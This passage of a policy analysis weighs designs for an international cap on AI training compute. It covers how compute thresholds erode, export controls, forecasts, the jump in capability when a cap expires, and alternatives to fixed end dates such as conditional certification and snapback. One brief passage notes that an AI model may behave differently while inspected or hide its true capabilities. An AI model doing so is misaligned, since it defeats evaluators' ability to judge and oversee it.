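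Falling prices add to the problem because more people can afford to try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that makes a given capability about 900 times cheaper after five years. A training run that cost $100 million at signing would then cost around $110,000.

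### Reasons to doubt a constant rate

The table's bottom row is hard to believe over eight years, because a single chip could perform 10¹⁸ operations in about a quarter of an hour. The Epoch AI essay raises the same doubt about past progress. Almost six years separate the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold between two designs that look fairly similar.

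Part of the explanation may be that the gains grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs in experiments at different scales. By the essay's account, the modern design was 6.3 times more efficient than an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, it would be more than 20,000 times more efficient. If so, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations that help at large scale, together with companies' growing budgets.

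If better methods depend on ever larger training runs, a cap on the size of those runs also slows improvement in the methods, and *g* falls once the cap takes effect. An improvement that saves a lot of computation at 10²⁵ operations might also save very little at 10²². However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The essay also reports that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, mainly because of better data. A cap would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

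Some of the measured progress also comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that the essay cites, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capability with 3 per cent of the computation. Distillation can spread a capability only after somebody has built it. The highest estimates of *g* may therefore be about right for a rule meant to stop an existing capability from spreading, but too high for a rule meant to stop anyone from developing a new one.

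A threshold based on training compute can sort models poorly by capability. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 3 scored 139 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests. That November, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145 after about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 80 times fewer. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or even 10²⁵, would have covered Grok 3 but not the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking.

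Most of the 80-fold difference was between companies, not a gain made over nine months. A third model, DeepSeek-R1, had already matched Grok 3's score in January 2025 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so xAI had used far more computation than it needed. This doesn't help a regulator much, because a threshold fails as soon as the most efficient developer can get under it.

### Capability gained after training

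Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better when they use more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could become as powerful as models above it in this way. None of the threshold rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) bases any obligation on the computation used to run a model.

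According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The group's newsletter essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models reached scores on some science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have required about ten times as much training computation. A single gain of that size would use up the whole tenfold margin in the table, and the published estimates of *g* mostly leave these gains out.

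*Beyond Training* also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same work quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

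However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that many techniques for longer reasoning reach a plateau beyond which more computation does not help. The user also has to pay for the extra computation every time, and Barnett points out that dangerous amounts might need large clusters of chips that inspectors would already be watching. That safeguard is weaker if a model reaches the dangerous level without unusually long reasoning, because a model trained on 10,000 chips can run on a few. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds useful for deciding which new models to examine more closely, a less ambitious goal than holding back a capability for five or eight years.

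### What chip controls did to Chinese AI

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The controls have no end date, but they show whether a country can keep advancing under a restriction.

Chinese developers kept advancing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the delay for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after an American company released a model with the same score.

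These figures measure different things, so they do not prove that the gap has been shrinking. A delay also depends on when it is measured. By 3 December the 64 days had become 93, because Moonshot had released nothing newer. All the comparisons leave out unreleased models, and American companies may have reached the same scores much earlier in private.

The controls probably did hold China back to some extent. Epoch AI's estimates for the main Chinese models of 2025 cluster between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of the largest American runs. From January to November the best of these models gained about six points on the index with almost no increase in computation, while the best American models gained about eleven. If a shortage of chips kept the Chinese training runs small, the controls succeeded in limiting computation. They did not stop capability from rising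 at a fixed level of computation, which is exactly what a compute threshold would have to cope with. (The estimates may undercount the later stages of training, where much of the improvement now happens.)

The United States took four years to close an obvious gap in its early chip controls, which covered shipments but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips that will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, said the rule aims to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already provide this service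 have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By a rough calculation, a company that rents just under that amount could repeat the training run of Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over two months at full speed, or in five or six months at the speeds training runs usually reach. The limit already allows the training of a model that was close to the best in the world in late 2025, and it will allow better ones as methods improve. But the American government can lower the limit on its own at any time, while the parties to a treaty would have to agree on a new one.

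Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, as export controls tighten and the United States cracks down on distillation. Even if that happens, the controls would have given the United States less than a year's advantage over a determined rival.

Today's gap between American and Chinese models is not a good guide for a restriction that also binds American companies. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December 2026 post, tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish what China develops with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from American work, for example through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers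 would soon run out of new American models to learn from. They might catch up quickly and then find it much harder to move ahead. Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American work, so a government could not safely assume either that China would overtake the United States or that it would stall.

### Choosing a date from forecasts

Anyone who sets an end date has to guess what AI will be able to do by then. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

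In August 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It solved 94 per cent by September 2026. If a government had used this forecast to set a restriction lasting from that August until 2030, AI would have come close to the level expected at expiry after thirteen months. The restriction would still have had about four years left, with a threshold and a list of dangers that its drafters had chosen for much weaker systems.

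Longer-range forecasts were further off. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

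Forecasters did better over shorter periods. In a survey about AI progress during 2025, reported by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These respondents expected more from AI by the end of 2025 than Todd did by the end of 2026, so a careful government could have found better forecasts, though it would have had to know in advance which forecasters to believe.

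Some forecasts also overestimated progress. Events have moved only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd thinks his median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, might also have been too high, though the outcome is still within the range he gave. A date based on the boldest predictions could therefore keep a restriction in place longer than necessary. A government would need to predict both AI capabilities and the harm people could do with them, and test scores are a poor guide to that harm.

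### The day after expiry

Nobody has paused development of the most advanced AI for years and then resumed it, so arguments about what would follow rest on estimates and analogies.

Capabilities could jump suddenly when a cap on training ends, because researchers would still have been finding better methods, manufacturers would still have been improving chips, and companies could still have been buying chips to run existing models. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a global prohibition begins. A published end date also gives them a reason to stockpile before it ends, because they know when the hardware has to be ready. Japan, for instance, began building its giant battleship *Yamato* the year after the naval limits expired.

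A sudden jump in capability after a cap ends could be more dangerous than steady progress to the same level. Without a cap, developers and governments encounter new capabilities one at a time and can learn from failures while the stakes are still fairly low. After a five-year cap, a company might go from a familiar model to one several generations ahead in a single training run. No company would want to pause for testing, because its rivals would have been waiting for the same date.

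The table uses the trends already mentioned to estimate how large a jump could be. It measures effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better methods. It assumes that methods improve threefold each year and that, without a cap, the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Where budgets stay flat, chips still deliver 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year.

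| Situation after five years | Effective compute for the largest run, compared with signing |
|---|---|
| No cap | About 760,000 times, reached step by step |
| Cap expires; chip buying and research continued at the old pace | Up to 760,000 times, available at once |
| Cap expires; research continued but hardware budgets stayed flat | About 900 times, available at once |
| Cap expires; budgets stayed flat and methods improved only 1.5-fold a year | About 28 times, available at once |

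A 900-fold step is about two and a half years of progress at the uncapped pace. In that case AI would still be two and a half years behind where it would have been without the cap, but it would make that much progress in the time it takes to train one model.

Defenders of a pause can reply that the 760,000-fold jump is very unlikely. Companies buy chips to build better models, and investors would have less reason to pay for them if the law prohibited better models for five years. Research would also slow if the best methods depend on larger runs. Finally, developers would struggle to make the jump in one step. The Epoch AI essay cites an OpenAI researcher's observation that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so a cautious company would need several intermediate runs.

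The best argument from supporters of a five-year restriction is that it would give people time to prepare. Safety researchers could study models that stay at roughly the same level, instead of starting again with every release. Governments could build inspection systems, and companies could secure their models against theft. Even the largest jump in capabilities after the restriction ended would only bring AI to the level it would have reached without the delay, and the knowledge gained would remain.

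The argument about investment is the least convincing of these. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, and customers pay them to use models that already exist. Barnett's proposed regime would allow that business to continue, so companies would still want more and better chips. The argument about research depends on how much the restriction covers. Barnett thinks holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research as well as training. Limits on research would also leave fewer unused methods when the restriction ends. The risk of a jump is therefore greatest under a rule that limits only training and has an end date set years ahead. A training cap is much easier to verify than a limit on research, so negotiators might well settle for it.

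Whether the pause is worth that risk depends on how much safety researchers can learn from weaker models. If the serious problems appear only in more capable systems, five years of study might leave researchers unprepared for the first model after the pause ends. If weaker models already have milder forms of these problems, the time would be very valuable.

### Where the Iran comparison fails

The Security Council restricted one country, Iran, and the states that imposed the limits gave up little more than some arms sales. A general cap on advanced AI would need the consent of the United States and China, and it would mainly restrict those two countries because they have the leading developers. They would give up revenue and possibly a military advantage. As Barnett notes, a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint of almost any kind requires each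 side to check the other. In that respect, a cap would be more like the naval treaties or New START than the embargo on Iran. The chip controls are closer to the Iranian case, because the United States imposes them on a rival.

The weapons on the Iran list were also mature technologies. A range of 300 kilometres described the same capability in 2023 as in 2015, and although Iran built up its own missile industry under the restrictions, it still needed factories, fuel and years of testing. A limit of 10²⁶ operations on AI training would correspond to a different level of capability each year.

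Iran did not make large arms purchases after the UN restrictions expired in 2020, but this is weak evidence of what AI companies would do after a cap on training runs ended. Iran depended on a foreign supplier, while a company that already owned the chips could start a larger training run the day the cap expired.

Breaches of an AI restriction are also harder to undo. The E3 could restore a ban on selling tanks to Iran, which would block any tanks not yet delivered. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary computer disk. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. Restoring a lapsed limit on training would not affect models that developers had trained in the meantime.

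## What could replace a fixed end date in an AI restriction?

The restrictions on Iran's arms and missiles ended on dates that negotiators had chosen years earlier. An AI restriction could instead end when inspectors certify that lifting it is safe, continue until its parties agree to end it, or tighten every year as methods improve. These designs avoid some of the weaknesses of a fixed date, but most give some government a new way to block a decision.

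### The case for end dates

Some legal scholars defend end dates in technology law. Sofia Ranchordás (2015) argues that regulators who cannot predict how a product will develop should consider when a rule applies as well as what it requires. They can pass temporary rules and review them regularly, or use a "sunrise clause", which delays a rule until a later date or a later stage of the technology. In *The Innovation State* (2015), she concedes that the real world is not a laboratory and that such trials have limits, but she thinks "some facts will be better than none".

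In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* she warns regulators not to rush into temporary rules, and suggests that rules for driverless cars, for example, could wait until the cars were in wide commercial use. Critics of temporary laws complain that nobody can plan around a rule that may expire. She replies in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that a little uncertainty now may keep the law in step with society and so make it more predictable in the long run.

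An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest recommends both sunset and sunrise clauses for AI. It calls applying old laws to new technology "a recipe for slowed progress".

That argument depends on outdated rules being too strict. A cap on training computation mostly becomes too loose over time, because better methods let developers build more capable models under the same cap. Fixing that would require lowering the cap rather than letting it expire. The argument works better for parts of an AI restriction that could become needlessly strict, such as a ban on a research method that turns out to be harmless.

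A second argument is that governments tend to keep emergency powers. Many countries put end dates on their COVID-19 laws so that the restrictions would last no longer than necessary, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*. AI restrictions that let officials inspect data centres and question researchers would be intrusive enough to raise the same worry.

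An end date can also make a measure easier to agree to. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed a draft bill that would override certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the draft "a straightforward trade with a sunset clause". States would stop enforcing laws on how companies develop AI models, and in return the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year.

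The restriction with an end date in that draft applied to states, not companies. The end date made a concession easier to accept, much as the planned expiry of the arms embargo did for Iran in 2015. But the compromise did not last long. By December, Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

### How often do temporary laws end?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often legislatures renew expiring laws. The legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who carried out a large empirical study of temporary legislation, complains of "a dearth of empirical studies" on how legislatures use it. In individual cases, some laws have been renewed and others have lapsed.

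Temporary security powers have often outlasted their original expiry dates. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act for an initial six months in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. In the United States, sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020.

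In September 1994, the US Congress banned assault weapons for ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban by amending another gun bill, but it then rejected that bill, and the ban expired on schedule that September.

From 1976, dozens of American states passed sunset laws that would close public agencies unless the legislature renewed them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, and that several states repealed their laws or replaced them with milder audits. The early reviews removed some agencies of little value, but the rest learned how to survive, and the reviews became routine. The institute still thinks end dates on individual regulations deserve a closer look.

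The difference may come from who would lose if the law expired. Police forces and public agencies work inside government and can lobby for their own powers at every renewal. The assault weapons ban restricted manufacturers and gun owners, who wanted it to end and only had to block its renewal. A limit on AI training would be more like the weapons ban, because wealthy companies would gain from its expiry. These are only a few cases, though, and a limit that created a large inspectorate might gain defenders inside government.

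### A fixed period

The simplest design is a pause of a stated length. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The more than 30,000 signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

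No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. The episode is poor evidence about six-month terms because the pause never began, but it suggests that a short term is not enough to persuade companies to stop when each expects its rivals to continue.

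The UN arms and missile restrictions expired after five and eight years, which gave Iran dates to wait for. A long AI pause with a fixed end date would do the same for companies and governments. This matters less with a very short pause. If the computation needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year, it falls by only about a quarter in 90 days. MIRI's *Summary* of its ideas on AI governance also defends a short pause because it would give governments time to prepare a stable long-term moratorium. But training resumes if the talks are unfinished when the pause ends, so the burden is on whoever wants the moratorium.

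Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, in the second part of his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The wait would start again with each such model, so the rule would remain in force after any one wait ended.

Testers might need more than 90 days to find a serious problem, or might find one just before the period ends. Amodei would also give the government power to block risky training. That power would help with a problem found late, if officials were willing to use it, but not with a danger that nobody had noticed.

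### Ending when a condition is met

A restriction could have no end date and last until the danger has passed. The UN sanctions imposed on Iran from 2006 to 2010 were to stay in place until the Security Council decided that Iran had complied.

The most detailed AI proposal of this type is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence.

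Article XV of the draft gives the agreement "unlimited duration". The restrictions are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are. They suggest several conditions for lifting the limits:

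- a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring

Someone would have to certify that the conditions for ending a restriction had been met. In Iran's case, the IAEA's Broader Conclusion could have ended the arms and missile limits early, and the agency had an established method for reaching it. Inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals, cameras and environmental samples to look for material that is missing or was never declared. The agency has reached the conclusion for more than seventy countries.

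AI has no equivalent of a nuclear inspector's finding. Inspectors can test an existing AI model, but to end a restriction they would have to certify that methods will work on systems nobody has built yet. Even existing models are hard to test because a model, unlike uranium, may behave differently while it is being inspected. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists "hiding its true capabilities" among the kinds of behaviour that evaluators should look for in an AI system.

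Drafters could avoid part of the problem by separating what inspectors can measure from what they cannot. A technical body could certify whether a country has declared its AI chips and whether thieves could copy a company's models, which is much closer to the IAEA's ordinary work. Whether the safety methods are good enough would remain a judgement, which the MIRI draft leaves to the two governments on its Executive Council, the United States and China. Either could block a lasting change to the treaty's limits.

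A restriction that ends only when governments certify success might never be lifted. One government could refuse to certify success because the freeze suited it, as the United States could with Iraq. There are two reasons to think an AI limit would be easier to end. First, the United States lost little from the sanctions on Iraq, but a government that blocked the end of a general training limit would also hold back its own companies. Second, open-ended measures can end when the parties reach a deal. The pre-2015 UN sanctions on Iran had no end date, and the Security Council lifted them in return for nuclear limits.

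The first reason is weaker if one of the two powers is ahead in AI. That country might like a freeze that preserved its lead, and the other might prefer a freeze to falling further behind. Either could then accept the cost to its own companies.

States have accepted permanent treaties before. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has unlimited duration and lets a member leave on 90 days' notice. But chemical weapons had little commercial value, and a state can leave that convention without giving up its chemical industry. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with cyberattacks or military strikes.

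Those terms make sense if one departure could endanger everyone. They also make joining much more frightening for a government that is unsure how AI will develop, and Koremenos's research suggests that states in that position prefer a finite term. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI under US law, but Congress has not passed it.

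### A date and a condition, whichever is later

Annex B ended each arms and missile limit on a fixed date or when the IAEA reached its Broader Conclusion, "whichever is earlier". If the negotiators had written "later", the arms embargo would not have expired in October 2020, because the IAEA had not reached that conclusion. Russia and China could not have ended the embargo by vetoing an extension, because it would not have needed one.

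An AI restriction with this design would last for a guaranteed minimum period and then end only if there were evidence of safety. Officials under pressure from companies would gain nothing by rushing to certify safety in the first year, because the restriction would stay in place until the minimum period ended. A five-year minimum would also suit people who agree with Scher and colleagues that five years would help but might not be enough.

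No major proposal has quite this form, though some come close. The 2023 letter asked for "at least" six months and argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, starts with measures that should prevent superintelligence for twenty years. In later phases, governments would build stable international institutions, and scientists would then develop the foundations for powerful AI under human control. The plan's summary does not set year 20 as the date when superintelligence becomes lawful.

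Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the team behind *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The scenario uses those years for safety research and for spreading power over the technology more widely. Because 2040 is only an estimate of when that work might be finished, a treaty that used it as an expiry date would lift the limits that year even if the work was incomplete.

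A restriction could last until a fixed date or until a condition is met, whichever is later. After that date, one government could still prolong the restriction by refusing to certify that the condition had been met, just as it could if there were no date. Such a clause would also have been hard to negotiate in 2015. Iran accepted a five-year arms embargo, but it would have seen little difference between a permanent embargo and one that lasted until an agency it distrusted declared Iran compliant. The clause may be easier to negotiate when it binds every party equally, because no state has to prove its innocence to the others.

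A drafter could add a final date, perhaps twenty years away, on which the restriction ends even without a certificate. That would reassure states that fear an endless freeze, but it would only postpone the problem of setting an end date without knowing the future.

### Periodic renewal

Renewal clauses differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, makes lapse the default. It would create a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that did not take part could not release such models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law "unless renewed by Congress".

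The end date applies to the programme, not to the ban on releasing untested models. But the ban only requires developers to take part in the programme, so it would have almost no practical effect after the programme closed.

This is close to the experimental lawmaking that Ranchordás recommends. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and then update it every year. By the seventh year Congress would have at least six versions of the plan, but it could still fail to pass any of them. Forty-one of the hundred senators can usually block a bill, so a minority opposed to testing could let the programme expire. Blocking renewal would take more opponents than in the Security Council, where a single veto is enough, but the assault weapons ban still was not renewed.

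Under the MIRI draft, the treaty would stay in force by default, whatever happened at the review conferences its members would hold every three years. Scher and colleagues chose three years, rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five, because AI changes quickly, and they think even three may prove too long.

Governments can ignore reviews of this kind. American agencies learned to survive sunset reviews that threatened to close them, so a conference with no power to end anything might achieve even less. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy considers a serious review of emergency laws central to whether sunset clauses work. The Hawley-Blumenthal reporting duty would fit well into a restriction that continues by default. Officials would have to publish what the limit had prevented and what burdens it had imposed, and legislators would have to vote on their recommendations, with the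 restriction staying in place if the vote failed.

A law can combine the two defaults, as the European Union's AI Act does. For five years from August 2024, the act gives the European Commission certain powers to update the rules. Those powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The duties that these powers support have no end date.

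If an AI treaty lapsed by default, the first power to decide it would do better without limits would only need to block an extension, as Russia and China could with the arms embargo. If the treaty continued by default, that power would lose this advantage but could still withdraw, as Japan did when it ended the naval limits for everyone.

### Limits that a technical body can adjust

If a compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, someone has to keep lowering it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold of 10²⁵ operations to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

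The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes updating much harder. The energy secretary could propose a new definition to replace the threshold of 10²⁶, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A technical correction would face the same obstacles as a new law. The sponsors had seen the problem, since the bill's reporting section calls for ways to deal with "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". They may have wanted to keep an agency from extending its own authority, a legitimate concern when the fines start at $1 million a day.

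Scher and colleagues try to combine speed with political control. The director-general of their treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. Each emergency change would therefore have its own sunset clause, and either government alone could let a tighter limit expire.

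The Iran case is a strong warning about that veto. Since September 2025, Russia and China have prevented the restored sanctions committee from updating its list of sanctioned names. If a technical body needs both major powers to approve each reduction, its threshold could become as outdated as that list. Scher and colleagues also propose limits on research, which would slow the threshold's erosion if states could enforce them. Without that slowdown, if efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years after signing would be as productive as one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at signing.

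Another option is to limit how quickly AI advances, as the bipartisan SAFE AI Act would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would let a federal AI centre require companies to set and respect bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development, and mentions no end date. One sponsor called the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Three members of the House published an outline in November 2026 and, as Targeted News Service recorded, a discussion draft on 2 December.

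A speed limit would stay useful longer than a fixed number, because officials would measure each new model against the previous one. But it depends on a good measure of capability, and test scores are only a rough guide to what a model can do. Most of the draft's measures would also start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A delayed start, which Ranchordás calls a sunrise clause, gives companies time to adjust. But at a threefold yearly gain, a compute threshold fixed when a law passed would be about five times weaker when it took effect 18 months later.

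People may reasonably object to letting officials rewrite a restriction on a major industry. A formula would leave officials less discretion. The parties could agree at the start that the threshold will fall by two-thirds every year unless they all vote to stop it. But they would have to choose the rate in advance, and published estimates of the true rate differ widely.

### Snapback

Snapback would let governments relax a limit on AI training while keeping a way to restore it. Suppose the United States and China raised their cap after a few years without problems. If either later reported a violation or a dangerous new capability, the old cap would return unless both agreed to keep the higher one.

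An AI treaty could avoid the weaknesses that appeared in the Iran deal's snapback mechanism in 2020 and 2025. It could name an arbitrator to rule on disputed notifications, keep snapback available for as long as the treaty lasts, and give inspectors a mandate that does not expire.

None of the major AI proposals contains a full snapback clause. The emergency power in the MIRI draft has nearly the opposite effect. A single refusal ends its tighter limit after thirty days, whereas a single veto under Resolution 2231 could have brought the old sanctions back. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but this would not restore a general limit. Hashim and colleagues report that the power would take effect almost immediately.

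Thirty days would also be too long to wait, because ten thousand current chips running at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, more than enough to finish a training run that the restored cap would forbid. The old limit would have to return on the day of the notification, with the vote afterwards. False alarms would then do more harm, but a government that raised one would be restricting its own companies as well as its rival's, which should discourage frivolous use.

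Snapback's main weakness is that it cannot recall a model that companies have already trained and copied, which makes it a poor safeguard against a single catastrophic system. It could still stop developers from building the next one. If inspectors knew where the large chip clusters were, a restored limit could also cover the models run on them, which would slow the use of a dangerous model even if copies survived.

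### One training limit under three designs

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, when a certain dangerous capability requires 10²⁶. Better methods then cut the number of operations required to a third each year. Neither government withdraws, but the two never agree on anything again. The table compares three versions of the treaty after five years.

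| | Five-year term | No end date, fixed number | No end date, number falls threefold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit after five years | None | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²² |
| Operations the capability then needs | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| When building it becomes lawful | After about 2.1 years | After about 2.1 years | Not within five years |
| Effect of one government refusing to agree | The limit ends | The number stays the same | The number keeps falling |

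The first two versions fail at the same moment, long before the five-year term ends, when they stop protecting against the capability their drafters had in mind. After the first expires, a company with 100,000 chips could legally carry out a run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the old limit, in about four months at full speed. The second is permanent and would still prohibit that run, so it would keep holding back the largest systems even with an outdated number.

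Under the third version, nobody could lawfully build the capability, but inspectors would struggle to enforce this. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At full speed, it could reach the year-five limit in a month and build the dangerous capability in about ten months. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller and cheaper machines than at the start.

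The result also depends on whether the parties correctly guessed how fast methods would improve. If methods improved tenfold each year, the capability would become lawful in just under two years, even with the limit falling on schedule. If they improved only twofold each year, the limit after five years would be about 1/76 of what the capability required. It would then forbid much harmless training, and either government could refuse to relax it.
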